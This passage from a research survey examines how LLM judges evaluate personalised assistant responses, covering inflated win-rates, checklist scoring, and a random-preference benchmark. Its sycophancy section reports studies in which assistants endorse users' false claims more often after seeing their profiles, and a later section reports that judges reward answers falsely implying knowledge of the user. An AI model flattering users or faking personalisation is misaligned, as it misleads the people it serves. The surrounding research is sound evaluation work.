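| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

People found the personalised response no better in 54.6% of cases, but this figure includes ties. Their average score was slightly above the neutral score of 3, so they didn't dislike personalisation overall. However, every LLM judge rated the personalised responses higher than people did.

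Llama's ratings correlate most strongly with people's, but they are also the most inflated. A judge can add a point to every personalised response without changing the correlation, because correlation depends only on which responses it rates higher than others. That point could turn many ties and narrow losses into wins, so a developer who chose Llama for its correlation would get the most exaggerated win-rate.

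The low correlations are partly due to the annotators, who were third parties and agreed with one another only moderately, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.33. Even an excellent judge would struggle to match such inconsistent ratings closely. Random disagreement doesn't explain the inflated averages, because it should push ratings down as often as up. The 1,101 human ratings also cover only 80 pairs of responses, so small differences between the judges mean little.

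Part of the inflation may come from phrases such as "given your interest in machine learning". A response can open with one of these and then continue exactly as a generic response would. The researchers had GPT-5.4 find the responses that explicitly mentioned a user attribute, then compared their average rating with that of the other personalised responses. People rated the responses with explicit mentions only 0.03 points higher. Several open-weight judges clearly preferred them, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.39 points lower.

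The models that wrote such phrases most often also tended to reward them most. Claude explicitly mentioned attributes in only 5% of its own responses. Across the five models, the rank correlation between writing mentions and rewarding them was 0.90, so the two rankings differed only by one swap between neighbours. Random rankings would match at least this well about 4% of the time. The pattern is plausible, but five models are too few to establish it.

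The responses with and without explicit mentions also came from different mixtures of models and probably differed in other ways. If a judge favours the way its own model personalises, it will appear to reward whatever that model does often. A cleaner test would add or remove only the explicit mention. For Ruth, one version might begin "Since you like quick answers" and the other might go straight to the advice. If the mention alone changes many verdicts in a test with real users, and the users don't care about it, the judge is rewarding something that doesn't make the response better for them.

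Users sometimes want a response to mention their history, so telling every judge to penalise such mentions would be too simple. Guo and colleagues interviewed eight users of companion chatbots and other assistants about memory. One liked being asked whether the jasmine from an earlier conversation had dried, because the question resumed a shared activity. Another was pleased when a character silently repeated a familiar gesture. A third wanted explicit references when the conversation was meant to revisit the past. The interviewees mostly valued continuity over announcements that the chatbot remembered something, but users with opposite tastes could still average out to a difference of 0.03 points.

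Newer judges may be less impressed by displays of memory. In Guo and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 preferred replies written with the Reconsider prompt, which discourages unnecessary mentions of remembered details, by 15 and 23 points overall. When a user wanted to celebrate after an exam, the ordinary reply suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and fear of failure, and both judges objected that this brought the worries back. But Reconsider also contains general advice on conversation. In a follow-up with two models, the full prompt beat a version without the memory rules by only 6 and 8 points, so those rules may account for less of the judges' preference than the main result suggests.

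Zhang, Liu and August also trained three small reward models on the human ratings. The models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings, no better than those of the stronger LLM judges. The researchers suggest that judges may need to learn each user's preferences rather than one standard for everyone.

Only the personalised assistant has facts about the user to mention, so this bias can inflate its win-rate even when the judge sees each pair in both orders.

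### Flattery and agreement

A judge that knows a user likes encouragement might prefer a response that agrees with the user's mistakes. Researchers call flattery and unwarranted agreement sycophancy. No published study appears to have tested whether seeing a user's history makes a judge reward sycophancy, but related experiments give reason to check.

Some judges favour agreement even when they have no information about the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used a set of requests that each contained a mistake. For each request, it generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score than the corrections on a significant share of the requests.

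Instructions can also make a judge more lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) assigned personas to judges, and a "lenient" persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10 points because the model accepted more wrong answers. Stronger judges hardly changed. A history full of encouraging responses might also lower a weak judge's standards, although it describes the user's taste and doesn't tell the judge how to grade.

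*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions to judges about what to value. The researchers had Claude Opus write grading criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the criteria rewarded agreement directly, such as the one for supportiveness, which favoured responses that "validate their views". The researchers then trained some copies of a small Llama model with judges that followed the criteria, and others with judges that followed the opposite criteria.

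The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 qualities, but the researchers had picked those qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 qualities picked at random, the first group's rate was higher for some and lower for others. The study shows that a judge's criteria can encourage unwarranted agreement, though the effect was small and the judges had no information about individual users.

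The evidence is stronger for assistants that read a user's profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages in which a user made a questionable claim. Adding that user's profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). Another user's profile made little difference, so the increase came from the profile's content. The researchers wrote each message to elicit agreement from a model that had seen that user's profile, which probably makes the effect larger than in ordinary conversations.

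*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects in 13 assistants. On a scale where 100% means no sycophancy, adding a profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76.2% to 10.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55.1% to 0.9%. Reversing the preference in the profile moved 94.8% of responses to the opposite side. But the scoring partly measured how far responses moved from a generic response towards the user's preferences. Personalisation is meant to cause some of this movement, so the scores probably overstate the harm.

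A judge may behave differently from an assistant because it reads two finished responses, and a correction in one can alert it to the mistake in the other. To test this, a developer could collect requests that contain a false claim, and pair each with one response that agrees with the claim and one that corrects it. For example, a user named Ruth might write that the rate on a variable-rate mortgage can never rise in the first year. The judge would compare the two responses with no history, with Ruth's history and with another user's. The responses should be equally long and polite. Otherwise, the judge might pick the agreeing one only because it is shorter and Ruth likes short answers.

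A judge that picks the response agreeing with the user can be predicting correctly, because users sometimes prefer agreement. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The gap widened to 23.4 percentage points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. A judge that predicts such choices accurately will raise the win-rates of flattering responses.

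A developer who also cares about accuracy therefore has to measure it separately, for example with a judge that is not shown the user's history.

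## Scoring against a checklist written for each user

Most of the judges in the earlier sections read about a user and give one overall verdict. A developer can instead turn the user's history into a checklist of criteria and have the judge check each one separately. SynthesizeMe's personas describe a user's tastes in a paragraph, while a checklist splits those tastes into statements that a response either meets or doesn't. Readers can then see which criteria decided a comparison.

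Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, score a response by the share of criteria it meets:

S = (number of criteria met) ÷ m

Here m is the number of criteria on the user's list, so S runs from 0 to 1. A language model that read Ruth's six choices might write the four criteria below. The last column shows how many of the six answers she chose meet each criterion.

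| Criterion | A (400-word plan) | B (three sentences) | Ruth's chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has at most three sentences | No | Yes | 5 of 6 |
| Takes under 30 seconds to read | No | Yes | 5 of 6 |
| Gives one answer, not several alternatives | Yes | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| Includes a worked example | Yes | No | 1 of 6 |
| Score | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | |

The response with the higher score wins the comparison, and equal scores are a tie. B therefore wins, and its narrow lead counts as much towards the win-rate as a lead of 1 to 0 would. The judge scores each response on its own, so the order of the responses can't affect the result. But four criteria allow only five possible scores, which makes ties common.

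The judge's mistakes can also erase a narrow lead. If the judge gets each check right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, then over the eight checks in the table B still wins 68% of the time, the scores tie 26%, and A wins 6%. An ordinary program can count sentences without error, so a developer should use the judge only for criteria that a program can't check.

### Learning a checklist from a user's writing

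Qiu and colleagues set three requirements for a checklist. It should be representative, covering the main features of the user's preferences. It should be consistent with the user, with criteria that hold across the user's history rather than coming from a single text. It should also be discriminative, separating the user's own writing from a good imitation.

Their histories contain what people wrote, not what they chose: Amazon reviews, Reddit posts or news headlines. The method, called PARL, has three steps:

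1. A model with eight billion parameters reads up to ten of a person's latest texts and writes ten criteria. Each criterion must describe one observable feature of how the person writes, whatever the topic.
2. A judge model checks each criterion against those same texts and drops any that they don't consistently meet. At the strictest setting, one failure is enough.
3. During training, the program takes another text by the same person and five models' attempts to write it. It rewards the first model for criteria that give the person's text a higher score than the imitations.

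The main part of the reward is a product with one term for each imitation:

σ(20 × (score of the user's text − score of the imitation))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A lead of 0.1 gives 0.88, a tie gives 0.5 and a deficit of 0.1 gives 0.12. Because the program multiplies the terms, a single convincing imitation lowers the reward. The PARL-A version also multiplies by the score of the user's own text, which favours criteria that the user actually meets.

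The requirements can conflict. At the strictest setting, Ruth's checklist would keep only the criterion about giving one answer, since all six of her choices meet it. Both interview responses also meet it, so they would tie. The researchers saw the same problem when they trained a model only to write criteria that the user's text would meet. On Amazon reviews, almost every text then passed, including those from a model with no information about the user.

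PARL-A did better. The table shows how often a text met every criterion on the user's list.

| Text | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Best imitation | 90.5% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| Model with no user information | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

Training raised the share of Amazon reviewers for whom the eight-billion-parameter model produced a usable checklist from 49% to 99%. Before training, the best imitation also passed the model's checklists slightly more often than the user's own text did on Reddit posts and headlines.

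However, the trained checklists separate personalised text from generic text far better than they separate two good attempts at personalisation. On Amazon reviews, the pass rates of the user's text and the best imitation add up to 183.7%, so both must have met every criterion in at least 83.7% of cases. The minimum is 62% for Reddit posts and 65% for headlines. The formula would count all of these cases as ties, so a developer comparing two versions of a personalised assistant could end up with few comparisons that have a winner.

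Qiu and colleagues also tested an ordinary history-conditioned judge, which read the same history and gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. It did reasonably well on Amazon reviews, but it scored some generic Reddit posts above the user's own and showed no clear pattern on headlines. The comparison favours the checklists because PARL was trained against five of the methods that produced the imitations, and the judge was not. The judge also scored each text separately, whereas most win-rates come from comparing two texts side by side.

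It is unclear how personal the checklists are. In one example, a reviewer's criteria include casual language with contractions, loosely joined sentences, and attention to whether a film is entertaining and suitable for families. The reviewer's own review of *Justice League* meets them, while a model's neat paragraph about "well-choreographed" action does not. Many people write casual reviews with run-on sentences, and most models don't unless asked, so criteria like these could partly be measuring whether a human wrote the text.

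Scoring each text against another user's checklist would show how much of the effect is specific to the user, but the researchers don't report this control. They did vary the length of the history. With no history, the best imitation's pass rate was 1.8 points higher than that of the user's own Amazon review. The user's review led by 0.2 points with five past texts, 1.9 with eight and 2.6 with ten. The history clearly helps, but a user with only as many past texts as Ruth has choices would gain little.

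How people write also differs from what they like to read. Ruth might write long, rambling emails but want three sentences from an assistant. A checklist of her writing habits would be better for scoring an assistant that drafts her emails than one that answers her questions.

### Judges that have the right criteria

Ma and colleagues tested how well a judge can check criteria by giving it criteria they already knew were right, from their Stack Exchange benchmark. The judge, Qwen2.5 32B, rated how well each response covered each criterion, from 0 to 2. Human raters gave each response one score from 1 to 5 for the whole list. The judge and the raters favoured the same response, or both gave a tie, in 2,758 of 2,830 pairs (97.5%). In most of the other 72 pairs, the judge gave a tie where the raters had a preference, and in nine it favoured the opposite response.

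The raters used the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement with the judge is weaker evidence for checklists than it appears. It shows that a person and a model can apply a list in the same way, but not that the list describes what the user would prefer.

The two responses in each pair were also very easy to tell apart, because one was meant to cover the criteria and the other to avoid them. When raters found a response unsatisfactory, the researchers had it rewritten, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters gave an average score of 0.97 to the responses that covered the criteria and 0.12 to the others.

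The judge's averages were 0.86 and 0.39, a gap of 0.47, compared with a gap of 0.85 in people's scores. When responses differ this much, a judge can miss nearly half of the gap and still pick the right one. Real systems are much closer together. When Ma and colleagues used this judge to compare six reward models by the answers that each selected from a small model's attempts, the average scores ranged only from 0.18 to 0.23. Agreement on pairs that are far apart is weak evidence that the judge can rank systems that close.

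In another of their tests, Gemini 3 Flash picked the intended response 98% to 99% of the time when it had the true criteria, and 72% to 76% of the time when it had no information about the user. Checking responses against the criteria seems much easier than working out what the criteria are, though it may have helped that the model had written the responses itself.

Users can supply this information themselves. In *Bespoke*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 30 people use a dedicated Google account for web searches and chats over three weeks. Each person then wrote five short questions and a detailed account of what they wanted to know. They rated several answers to each question from 1 to 5 on depth, tone, style of explanation and how well each answer met their need, and gave reasons for their scores.

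GPT-5 scored each new answer after reading the person's account of what they wanted, their ratings of other answers to the same question, and a scoring guide it had written from those ratings. The table shows the correlation between its scores and the person's own on 300 answers whose ratings it had not seen.

| What the judge reads | Need | Depth | Tone | Style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
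| General definitions only | 0.374 | 0.356 | 0.639 | 0.474 | 0.461 |
| The user's stated need and scores | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.874 | 0.689 | 0.805 |
| The same, with written feedback | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.900 | 0.784 | 0.853 |

These are first-person judgements, so they are better evidence about users than the 97.5% figure. Most of the gain came before the judge saw any written feedback. The feedback added 0.048 on average and helped most with style, where it is hard to tell from a score alone what the person disliked. One participant marked down the tone of one answer for its emoji and exclamation marks, and that of another more heavily because it felt "full of intellectual vanity".

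The second row adds the stated need, the scores and the scoring guide all at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The stated need may have contributed a lot. To get varied answers, the researchers had Gemini guess several needs that might lie behind each question and then answered each version. A judge given the real need can easily spot an answer to a different one.

The method also requires the user to have rated other answers to the same question, so it can't judge a response to a new request. It is better suited to a fixed set of test questions, where participants could rate a few answers to each question once and the judge could then score every new version of the assistant. The developer would still need new ratings from time to time, because a judge that matches people's ratings of old answers may misjudge a new style of answer.

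### Voting instead of averaging

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SenseJudge*, use a different method that never scores a response on its own:

1. A language model reads each of a person's past choices and writes a statement of preference that could explain it.
2. A judge uses each statement in turn to predict all of those past choices.
3. The program tries different sets of statements and keeps the one whose majority vote matches the most choices.
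4. For a new pair, the judge compares the two responses once under each statement in the set, and the majority decides.

Here, the judge compares two responses on how well they would suit someone who likes short answers, whereas with a checklist it checks whether a response has at most three sentences. This suits preferences that are a matter of degree, and the judge has to pick a winner each time. But the order in which the responses appear affects the result again, and the number of comparisons grows with the number of statements. A vote can also hide exceptions. If each of Ruth's six choices produced one statement, five would probably favour B, and the one about the mortgage would never change the result.

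The researchers tested the method on three annotators, who all judged the same 1,000 pairs. Four small and medium-sized models agreed with the annotators 63.3% of the time on average when given no preferences, and 70.7% with the method. This 7.4-point gain is larger than most of the gains from personas in the earlier sections.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from personalisation. Li and colleagues could have tested this by predicting one annotator's choices from another's statements, since all three judged the same pairs, but they don't report doing so. One judge gained 15.5 points on coding and 13.9 on logic, where correctness should matter more than taste, so some of the improvement may come from standards that all three annotators shared, or from asking the judge several times and taking a vote. The baseline judges also saw no past choices, so the test doesn't show whether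 writing out preferences works better than giving the judge those choices directly.

The method used ten choices from each of eight kinds of task, or 80 per person, which is far more than most users in Chatbot Arena have made. Even ten choices are few for the third step. Ten statements can form 1,023 sets, and the program tests each set on the same choices that the model used to write the statements, so some sets will match those choices well by luck.

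### Wrong criteria, equal weights and missing preferences

A judge can apply a checklist perfectly and still pick the wrong response if the checklist itself is wrong. If Ruth is nervous about Thursday and wants the full plan, B will still win by 0.75 to 0.50 even when all eight checks in the first table are correct. Running the judge again or using a different judge will give the same scores, which can make the result look trustworthy. Holding out a few of each user's choices and testing whether the checklist predicts them will catch some of these mistakes.

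The formula gives every criterion the same weight, which may not match what the user cares about. The first two criteria on Ruth's list both measure length, so length counts twice. If the developer merges them, each response meets two of the three remaining criteria, and B's win becomes a tie. If the developer instead keeps the original list but gives the worked example three times the weight of any other item, to match how much it matters to Ruth, A wins by 4/6 to 3/6.

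Estimating such weights from six choices would be mostly guesswork. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* learns them from other users' choices, which is more practical, but those weights describe an average user and may not fit Ruth.

Longer lists don't solve the problem. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded their model for writing more criteria, the average number that survived rose from 4.0 to 6.6 per user, but the best imitation then passed slightly more often than the user's own text. They suggest that the extra criteria were redundant or generic.

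Small changes in a criterion's wording can affect the scores as much as weights do. Ruth wanted a worked example when she asked about a mortgage. If the criterion says "includes a worked example when the question is about money", it doesn't apply to the interview question, and B wins 3/3 to 1/3. If it says "when a lot depends on the answer", it does apply, and B's lead shrinks to 3/4 against 2/4. Her one mortgage choice fits both versions equally well.

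Some preferences are hard to put on a list. The participant who complained of intellectual vanity probably could not have written that criterion before seeing the answer, and two judges might disagree about which responses it covers. Others concern balance. A user may like a little humour but dislike a lot, or accept a long answer only if every paragraph is useful. A criterion such as "contains humour" would miss this. Narrow questions about style, such as which response is more formal, are easier to check but cover only part of what people care about.

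A developer might collect an overall verdict from a judge that sees the user's preference history, as well as the checklist scores. If the two disagree about a pair of responses, the checklist may be missing something that matters to the user, or the judge may have been swayed by an irrelevant detail. These pairs are the most useful ones to show to the users themselves.

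## Randomising preferences to cancel judge bias

Checklists make a judge's verdicts easier to inspect, but they don't remove its biases. Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), a benchmark from May 2026, makes those biases cancel out on average. It tests whether an assistant can infer from a user's writing which style of response they like. The users are artificial, and a random draw decides which style each kind of user likes. A judge's bias towards warm or long answers therefore helps an assistant with some users and hurts it equally with others.

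### Fake personalisation

The benchmark's developers first tested how much a judge rewards the mere appearance of personalisation. They took 100 requests from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Qwen3.5-27B, which had no information about any user, answered each request three times: once with no special instructions, once with an instruction to be warm, and once with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, also answered each request.

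GPT-OSS-120B then rated every answer for overall quality and personalisation. It rated personalisation with no information about the user, with a random profile of attributes, and with a persona from a public set of fictional Americans. The table compares each group of answers with Qwen3.5-27B's ordinary answers.

| Answers | Quality | Personalisation, no user information | Personalisation, attribute profile | Personalisation, persona |
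|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written as if the model knew the user | −19.9% | +369.0% | +12.5% | +119.9% |
| Written warmly | −5.5% | +106.8% | +14.3% | +36.3% |
| From the smaller model | −38.3% | −18.0% | −30.0% | −16.0% |

No answer used any information about a user, so a good judge should have given them all similar scores for personalisation. Instead, GPT-OSS-120B rated the answers that falsely implied knowledge of the user as worse overall but far more personalised. A profile or persona reduced this effect but did not remove it. The judge also gave the smaller model lower personalisation scores, so it was partly rating general quality.

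The percentages are large partly because the ordinary answers scored low. Some of the reported averages are below 1, on a scale that is supposed to run from 1 to 10, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. But the direction of the effect fits Zhang, Liu and August's finding that human raters gave much less weight than several LLM judges did to explicit mentions of a user's details.

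### How the benchmark works

APM has ten user attributes, such as verbose, anxious and tech-savvy, and ten response traits, such as casual, gentle and elaborate. The developers started with about 100 candidates for each list and used statistical analysis to choose ten with little overlap. In the standard version, each user has one of the attributes or its opposite. GPT-OSS-120B creates the user's history by rewriting two UltraChat requests as that person might have written them. For example, the phrase "nervous about" appears over 6,000 times as often in anxious users' requests as in those of users without that attribute.

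A hidden matrix, C, links the attributes to the traits. A program creates it by pairing each attribute with one trait at random, then choosing with equal probability whether users with that attribute like or dislike the trait. For example, anxious users might like casual answers in one run of the benchmark and dislike elaborate ones in the next. The developers used ten of the roughly 3.7 billion possible matrices, each in a separate run.

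An assistant can't do well by assuming that anxious people want gentle answers, because that is true only by chance. It has to learn the links between traits and preferences from 4,000 training users whose preferences follow the same matrix. The developers then test it on 1,000 other users.

The judge, again GPT-OSS-120B, knows nothing about the user. It only rates how strongly a response shows each trait, from 1 to 10. A program combines these scores into a reward:

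r = p₁J₁ + p₂J₂ + … + p₁₀J₁₀

Here Jⱼ is the judge's score for trait j, and pⱼ is the user's preference for that trait. In the standard version, pⱼ is 1 if the user likes the trait, −1 if the user dislikes it and 0 if it doesn't matter. The response with the higher reward wins. Suppose the judge scores one response 8 for casualness and another 3. The rewards are 8 and 3 for a user who likes casual answers, so the first response wins, but −8 and −3 for a user who dislikes them, so the second wins.

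Judges seem to agree more on narrow questions like these than on which response is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes. When two judges disagreed about the overall winner, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

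That figure leaves out two judges with severe position bias and any comparison in which a judge's answer changed with the order of the responses. Agreement was also much lower on some attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). The study's human test, with only seven raters and 23 cases, showed the same pattern.

### Why the preferences are random

If a benchmark instead uses plausible preferences, such as gentle answers for anxious users, the assistant and the judge can share a stereotype, just as they can share a mistaken profile of the user. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles led models to stereotype users rather than personalise responses, although real conversation histories from PRISM partly offset this.

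*PersonaFactory* (2026) shows why tests with plausible preferences are hard to interpret. A language model chose a response style to suit each invented user, and an LLM judge preferred the chosen style to a random one by 60.0% to 39.9%. This result may reflect accurate inferences about the users, or only assumptions that the model and the judge share about which style suits whom. The chosen style also only tied with replies that had no assigned style. In APM, such shared assumptions would give no advantage on average.

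Plausible assumptions about what people prefer can also be wrong. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept one style or matched its style to theirs. People were more satisfied with the fixed style, and even rated the matching chatbot as less adaptive. The researchers suspect that its changes in style made it seem incoherent, so the result may reflect a preference for consistency more than for a particular style. Even so, a benchmark that assumed people want a chatbot to match their style would have rewarded the less satisfying one.

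### Why the judge's biases cancel

Suppose there is one attribute and one trait, and the judge gives every response 8. The coin flip makes the reward +8 or −8 with equal probability, so the average is zero. If the judge is more lenient and gives every response 10, the reward is +10 or −10, and the average is still zero.

The general proof follows the same idea. Let aᵢ be 1 if the user has attribute i, −1 if the user has its opposite and 0 otherwise. The user's preference for trait j is then the sum of Cⱼᵢaᵢ over all the attributes. If an assistant ignores the user's history and writes response y, its expected reward is

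E[r] = Σⱼ Σᵢ E[Cⱼᵢ aᵢ Jⱼ(y)] = Σⱼ Σᵢ E[Cⱼᵢ] × E[aᵢ Jⱼ(y)] = 0

The second step works because the program draws C independently of the user, the request and the response. The last step works because every entry of C is zero on average. The proof assumes nothing about how the judge scores, so it holds for any judge without access to the matrix. It also holds when users write the test requests in their own style. An anxious request may get a gentler answer from any assistant, which would link aᵢ to Jⱼ(y), but the proof keeps those two terms together.

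An average reward of zero doesn't guarantee a win-rate of 50%. If a user's preference for casual answers is +3 in a quarter of draws and −1 in the rest, the average is zero, but the less casual response wins 75% of the time. For a 50% win-rate, each possible set of preferences must be as likely as its opposite. The coin flips in APM meet this condition.

To see why this is enough, take two responses, A and B, from assistants that both ignore the history. Let dⱼ be the judge's score for A on trait j minus its score for B. The difference in reward is

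S = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + p₁₀d₁₀

A wins if S is positive and B wins if it is negative. Reversing all of the user's preferences changes S to −S. Because the reversed preferences are as likely as the original ones, A and B are equally likely to win. If 20% of comparisons are ties, each wins 40%, and counting a tie as half a win gives each a win-rate of 50%.

The developers also applied this idea to the answers from their first experiment. They had the judge score each answer on the ten traits, then reversed each score with 50% probability (a reversed 8 became a 3). The averages for the four groups of answers ranged from 5.40 to 5.52, close to the midpoint of 5.5. This confirms that the method removes the advantage of pretending to know the user. However, a judge that scored at random would produce the same averages, so they aren't evidence that the trait scores are accurate.

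Both proofs describe an average over all possible matrices. In a single run, an assistant that ignores the history can still score higher by luck, for example if its answers to anxious requests are naturally gentle and the matrix happens to make anxious users like gentleness. Another matrix would offset that gain, but the gains and losses may not cancel exactly over ten runs.

### Results

The developers compared several ways of personalising responses with the same model's ordinary responses:

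- Routing trains a small classifier on the training users. The classifier reads a new user's history and picks one trait to increase or reduce, which gives 20 options.
- Retrieval finds three similar training users and puts either examples from them or a summary in the assistant's prompt.
- Prompt optimisation trains the assistant to use a compact numerical representation of the user.

The experiments also included an assistant that was told the user's true preference. The table gives the win-to-loss ratio from the standard version, averaged over the ten runs, with the equivalent win-rate excluding ties in brackets.

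| Method | Qwen-3.5-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.04 (51%) | 1.01 (50%) |
| Retrieval, examples | 1.17 (54%) | 0.99 (50%) |
| Retrieval, summary | 1.16 (54%) | 0.98 (49%) |
| Prompt optimisation | – | 1.00 (50%) |
| Routing | 1.79 (64%) | 1.40 (58%) |
| True preference supplied | 2.88 (74%) | 1.64 (62%) |

The first row is close to 1, as the proof predicts. Routing clearly beats the other methods on both models. Its ratio on Qwen had a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs, far less than its lead over retrieval. The ranking stayed much the same when the developers used a matrix that linked every attribute to every trait with varying strength.

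Even when given the true preference, Qwen lost about a quarter of the comparisons that had a winner. The developers note that a short factual question leaves little room for style, and that an ordinary response sometimes suits the user by chance. A win-rate of 64% is therefore better than it looks, at about three-fifths of the way from 50% to the 74% that Qwen reached when it knew the preference.

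Routing's ratio on Qwen rose with longer histories, from 1.52 with one past request per user to 1.79 with two and 2.21 with four, which is a win-rate of 69%. Retrieval with summaries also improved, from 1.03 to 1.23, while retrieval with examples hardly changed.

Routing also depends on having many training users, and its ratio was only 1.23 with 500 of them. This dependence is a serious limitation outside the benchmark, because the classifier can learn from other users only if people who write alike also like the same things, as they always do in APM.

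The ratio also depends on how many attributes and traits the benchmark includes. With two of each, routing reached 4.61, or a win-rate of 82%. The figures are therefore useful for comparing methods within APM, but they don't predict how often real users would prefer the personalised response.

The reward depends only on style, so a false answer in the right style can win. Routing lowered Qwen's accuracy from 81.0% to 70.5% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and from 92.9% to 78.8% on BBQ, a test of social bias. The developers describe the drops across their methods as generally small, but many other developers would not accept losses this large for better style.

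### How accurate the judge has to be

The proofs establish the score of an assistant that ignores its users, but they don't show that the judge is accurate when an assistant personalises its responses. Suppose an assistant knows each user's preference and writes casual answers for the half who like them and formal answers for the other half. The last column shows its average reward with three judges.

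| Judge | Score for casual answers | Score for formal answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the styles apart well | 8 | 3 | (8 − 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5 |
| Same, but adds two points to everything | 10 | 5 | (10 − 5) ÷ 2 = 2.5 |
| Barely tells them apart | 6 | 5 | (6 − 5) ÷ 2 = 0.5 |

General leniency makes no difference, but a judge that can't recognise a trait hides real personalisation.

The developers therefore tested judges before choosing one. They asked each judge how well a response showed a trait and, separately, how well it avoided it. The two scores should add up to about 11, and one should fall as the other rises. A judge that gives a response 8 for being casual and 8 for avoiding casualness fails this test. GPT-OSS-120B did well on both measures and was much faster than the two Qwen models that did similarly well.

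These tests measure a judge's consistency but not its agreement with people. If a judge treated every long answer as elaborate, its two scores could still add up to 11. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared ratings from 151 people with those from three LLM judges. Across the 25 models' average ratings, the correlation between people and judges was 0.53 for verbosity and 0.25 for deference, which includes withholding opinions.

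The judges' verbosity ratings also correlated more strongly with word count (0.87) than people's did (0.44). Some of this difference comes from noise in people's average ratings, and correcting for it would raise their correlation to about 0.8. Still, the low agreement on deference suggests that judges' ratings should be checked against people's for each trait separately.

Routing also learns from scores given by the model that judges its final responses, as PReF may have done in its simulated tests. GPT-OSS-120B fills both roles and writes the users' histories. The random matrix doesn't correct for this, because the proofs no longer apply when routing uses the user's history. Having a different model, or people, score the final responses would show how much of routing's lead remains.

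### Artificial users

The developers used artificial users because they knew of no large set of real conversations labelled by style, and collecting real users' judgements on this scale would have cost too much. Some of the artificial histories are less subtle than real ones would be. For example, "tech savvy" is among the most typical phrases in requests from tech-savvy users, and a classifier could learn to look for it.

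Tests with simulated users can also favour different methods from tests with people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two ways of learning a person's preferences from their edits to summaries. With GPT-4o playing the users, both methods beat a version without personalisation after one edit, then stopped improving. With 30 real participants, only one method improved over time, and the people in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences. Summaries edited for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words) when GPT-4o edited them and 88 when people did. The human groups had only 8 to 13 members and the researchers excluded many participants, so the study is better evidence that simulated users edit differently from people than it is about which method is best.

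Arbitrary preferences also leave out real patterns that an assistant could legitimately use. Gârbacea and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena users' topics and writing style help predict which models they prefer, although the rankings for individual users were noisy. If anxious people tend to like gentle answers, an assistant that knows this would serve them better from the first message, but APM gives no credit for that knowledge. An assistant with a low score is poor at learning unfamiliar links between users and styles, but it might still do well with real users whose tastes are more predictable.

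A developer can't assign random preferences to real users, but can keep the narrow trait scores and learn their weights from people's choices, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did with its criteria. Cao and colleagues did the same with existing preference datasets and benchmarks. Learning new weights for the 87 attributes raised the judges' average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels from each dataset, this worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested. However, learned weights can bring back the judge biases that APM's random preferences cancel.
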